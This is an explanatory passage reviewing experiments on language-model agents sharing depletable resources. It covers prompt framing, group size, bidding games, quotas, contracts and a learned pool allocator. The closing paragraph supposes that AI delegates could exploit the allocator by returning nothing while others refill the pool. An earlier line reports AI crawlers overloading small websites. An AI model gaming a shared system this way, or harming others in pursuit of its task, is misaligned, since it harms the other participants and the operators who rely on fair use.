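Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four with any mix of prompts. In groups of 64, even when all the prompts were collective, total welfare was only halfway between the worst and best possible totals. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size, but both models' results got worse as groups grew when most of the prompts were selfish.

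The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy each other's choice of model and prompt. Users were more likely to copy someone whose agent had earned more. The table shows the results for the pool game after 2,000 rounds of copying.

| Agents in each group | Users with a collective prompt | Share of possible welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some of them, by chance, contained only collective agents and earned far more than the rest. If half of all users have collective prompts, about 1 in 16 groups of four will contain only collective agents, but practically no groups of 64 will. Users in large groups therefore have little chance to see that they earn more when everyone shows restraint.

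This simulation shows which prompts would spread if users copied successful ones. It doesn't show whether real users would do this, or how quickly. The agents had only two possible actions and couldn't communicate or revise their programs during a game. The results also varied with how strongly users favoured high earners, though larger groups always had a greater risk of poor results.

### More cooperation than theory predicts

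Language-model agents reached much better joint results in some of the tests by Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. In one game, agents bid for a fixed capacity, such as space on a computer network. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents, an agent that bids x against y earns

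2x/(x + y) − x

At the Nash equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9. Each then has a reason to raise its bid, since bidding about 0.35 against the other's 0.1 earns about 1.2. Over ten rounds, however, the agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result.

The other game has the same form as the two farms' aquifer. Each agent earns x(15 − x − y), so both take 5 units and earn 25 at the Nash equilibrium. The best equal split is 3.75 units each, which earns each agent about 28. Both agents began at 5. One cut its use to 4 in round two, and by round five both were taking 3.75. When the researchers made one agent overuse the resource, the other took more, then returned to 3.75 after its rival cut back. Cooperation weakened in round nine and ended in round ten. In their written reasoning, the agents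 worked backwards from the last round and gave less weight to cooperation as that round approached. In equilibrium theory, the same reasoning extends back to round one, which would rule out cooperation from the start.

The study's main weakness is that its results depended heavily on the prompt. In the bidding game, the prompt included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone and instructions to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. When agents were told only to maximize profit in the current round, they settled at the Nash equilibrium. When they were told to maximize profit over all rounds, without this advice, they changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

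Each agent knew what the resource was worth to itself but not to the others, and assumed the others were like itself. The agents cooperated when their valuations were similar. When one valued the resource much more than the other, both suddenly switched to selfish play. In larger groups, cooperation also required agents to see each other's individual choices. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total was enough to calculate their own earnings.

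The agents use the whole capacity however much they bid, so low bids save them money at the seller's expense without conserving anything. The bidding results are therefore evidence that language models can coordinate, but not that they will protect a pool that regrows.

### One sentence in the prompt

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, examined how an agent's first request depends on the wording around it. Each of four group members takes between 0 and 30 tokens. Each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, where X is the total the group takes. At the Nash equilibrium, each member takes about 18.4 tokens and earns 8.5. The group does best if each member takes about 11.5 tokens and earns 13.2. Above a total of 92 tokens, the resource collapses.

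Seven models each made one choice with the same payoffs and no information about the others' choices. Most prompts included a pre-filled number of tokens and a sentence about it. The table shows how much each sentence raised the probability of choosing that number, averaged over the models and six pre-filled numbers.

| What the sentence told the model about the number | Average increase in probability |
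|---|---|
| It is pre-selected, and you can change it | 53 percentage points |
| It has been pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 |
| It is shown by default, and you can select whatever you prefer | 42 |
| The system suggests it, and you can choose your own | 70 |

The effect varied widely between models. A pre-filled 26 would collapse the resource if all four members accepted it. GPT-5.4 had a 27% chance of accepting it under the first wording and 88% under the second. Llama 3.3 almost always accepted 18 under three of the wordings, but almost never under the third wording in the table. That wording also made models less likely to accept 11, which is close to the best number for the group.

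Each model answered once, separately, with its reasoning switched off, and never saw how its answer affected a pool. The experiment shows that wording can change an agent's first request, but not whether that change lasts. Montero-Porras and colleagues note that in an earlier study with people, a pre-filled number changed how much players took at first, but the effect faded over repeated rounds after the number was removed.

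### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute their results to the models themselves.

| Study | Agents' goals | What they knew about others' actions | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Same | What happened nearby | About 1,000 steps per game | Depletion, then recovery through exclusion |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Same | Nothing directly | 24, number hidden | Depletion when regrowth was too slow |
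| Willis and colleagues | Selfish or collective | How many showed restraint | 20 | Much worse in large groups |
| Yao and colleagues | Same or different valuations | Totals, or each agent's choice | 10, number known | Cooperation with a prompt that advised it |
| Montero-Porras and colleagues | Same | Nothing | 1 | Choices followed the wording |

The effect of scarcity is the clearest, because the electricity experiment changed only the reserve's growth rate and kept the prompt the same. Agents that look responsible when the reserve grows quickly look reckless when it grows slowly, so a test with a plentiful pool is weak evidence of how they will behave in a shortage.

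The stated goal also affects whether agents deplete the pool. Agents told to "maintain your own supply" depleted it, while those advised to signal, match and punish cooperated. That advice is useful when rounds repeat, because an agent can respond to what another did in the previous round. This is harder if the agent sees only a falling reserve and can't tell who caused it. None of the four 2026 studies let agents talk to each other, so they don't show whether communication would help.

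Few of these experiments involve parties with different private goals. Yao and colleagues came closest by giving agents different valuations, and cooperation broke down when the valuations were far apart. But the agents all wanted the resource for the same purpose and at the same time. Differences in purpose or timing could make sharing easier, for example if one farm needs water in spring and another in autumn.

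### Monitoring, sanctions and quotas

Ostrom and her colleagues showed that overuse isn't inevitable. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise, communities can sustain shared resources by monitoring use, applying graduated sanctions (mild at first, heavier for repeated offences), and making rules at several levels, such as the village and the region. The electricity game had none of these. The beam in the orchard was a crude sanction, since an agent could use it on anyone, including agents that had harvested carefully.

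According to Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, people in laboratory studies also cooperate more when they can talk, see who is trustworthy or vote to exclude members who don't contribute. Players often choose to join games where they can punish such members, even at a cost to themselves.

Someone has to be able to impose such rules on AI agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. An organisation that runs all the agents can control the whole system. Several organisations that share a platform can agree on common rules, but none of them controls all the agents. On the open internet, there is no central authority. Willis and colleagues report that AI companies' crawlers, competing to download training data there, have already sent so many requests to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went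 down.

A fixed quota can fail when the reserve runs low. Suppose the four electricity users may take 9.17 kWh a night in total, the most the reserve can regrow at the lowest growth rate. If the reserve holds 30 kWh, it stays there. But if it falls to 25 kWh after a bad week, it regrows by only 8.9 kWh, and the same quota drains it a little more each day. A safer quota would fall when the reserve is low.

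### Binding contracts

Agents could also commit themselves in advance through binding contracts, which Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell have studied in learning agents. The two villages with 8 tonnes of fish show how this could work. Without a contract, both take 4 tonnes and end with 4 each, although they would have 5 each if both took 2. Suppose they sign a contract under which any village that takes 4 tonnes owes the other 1 tonne next year.

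| | B takes 2 | B takes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes 2** | 5, 5 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| **A takes 4** | 4.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

Each village now does better by taking 2, whatever the other does. Any penalty above half a tonne would have this effect. Both villages have a reason to sign because each expects to end with 5 tonnes instead of 4.

Private goals make it harder to set the penalty. If village A is short of food and values a tonne this year at 1.5 times a tonne next year, it gains 1.5 by taking 4 instead of 2. A penalty of 1 tonne won't stop it, and village B may not know this when the villages sign. Someone also has to measure the catches and enforce the payment. There is some evidence that contracts can work for people. Koster and colleagues cite experiments in which players cooperated more when they could sign contracts that set minimum contributions.

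### An allocator trained by reinforcement learning

Koster and colleagues trained an AI to divide a pool among groups of four people. The pool held at most 200 units. Each round, the allocator gave some of it to the players, who decided how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, so a player who returned about 71% of what they received replaced it in full. The game ended if the pool reached zero. Players earned money for what they kept. They knew the level of the pool and everyone's choices, but not how many rounds there would be.

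The researchers compared the allocator with three fixed rules. An equal rule gives each player a quarter of the pool. A proportional rule divides it in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, and a mixed rule averages the two. For example, if the pool has 100 units and the players last returned 30, 20, 10 and 0, the equal rule gives each player 25. The proportional rule gives them 50, 33, 17 and 0, and the mixed rule gives them 37.5, 29, 21 and 12.5.

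To train the allocator, the researchers first recorded several hundred games between people and built simulated players that imitated them. The allocator then learned by playing with these players, and its reward was the total that all the players kept. Finally, each rule managed the pool for 40 new groups of real people.

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Of those, games with all four players still active |
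|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 100% |
| Mixed | 30% | 100% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned allocator | 65% | 55% |

Under the equal rule, players could return nothing and still get a full share, so most pools soon ran out. The proportional rule preserved more pools, but a player who returned nothing in one round had nothing to return in the next and was out permanently. The learned allocator produced about 150% more in total for the players than the proportional rule did, and divided it more equally. It excluded players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and more equal when the pool was full.

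Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a simple rule that mixes the equal and proportional rules. The weight on the equal rule is (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. This weight is 100% when the pool is full, 32% at 190 units, 10% at 180 and almost nothing at 150.

Suppose the pool is full and everyone receives 50 units. If one player keeps all 50 and the others return 71% of theirs, the pool falls to 150 and that player gets almost nothing in the next round. If the others then return 80% of what they receive, the pool is nearly full again after about three rounds, and the excluded player gets a substantial share.

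In a second experiment, the simple rule earned players about as much as the learned allocator and divided the earnings more equally. A retrained allocator later earned players slightly more in total but again divided the earnings less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The comparison was slightly uneven because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but described only the aim of the learned allocator.

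The allocator's success doesn't seem to depend on players being new to the game. When groups played three games in a row, earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained allocator and fell under the proportional rule.

The allocator based its decisions on how much players returned, not on what they said they wanted. Returning more cost them money, so they couldn't improve their position just by making a false claim. But all the players had the same goal of earning money, and they could take from the pool only what the allocator gave them. All the participants came from the UK and the USA. Koster and colleagues didn't test the allocator with AI delegates, which might learn to exploit its generous allocations, for example by returning nothing whenever they expect the others to refill the pool.
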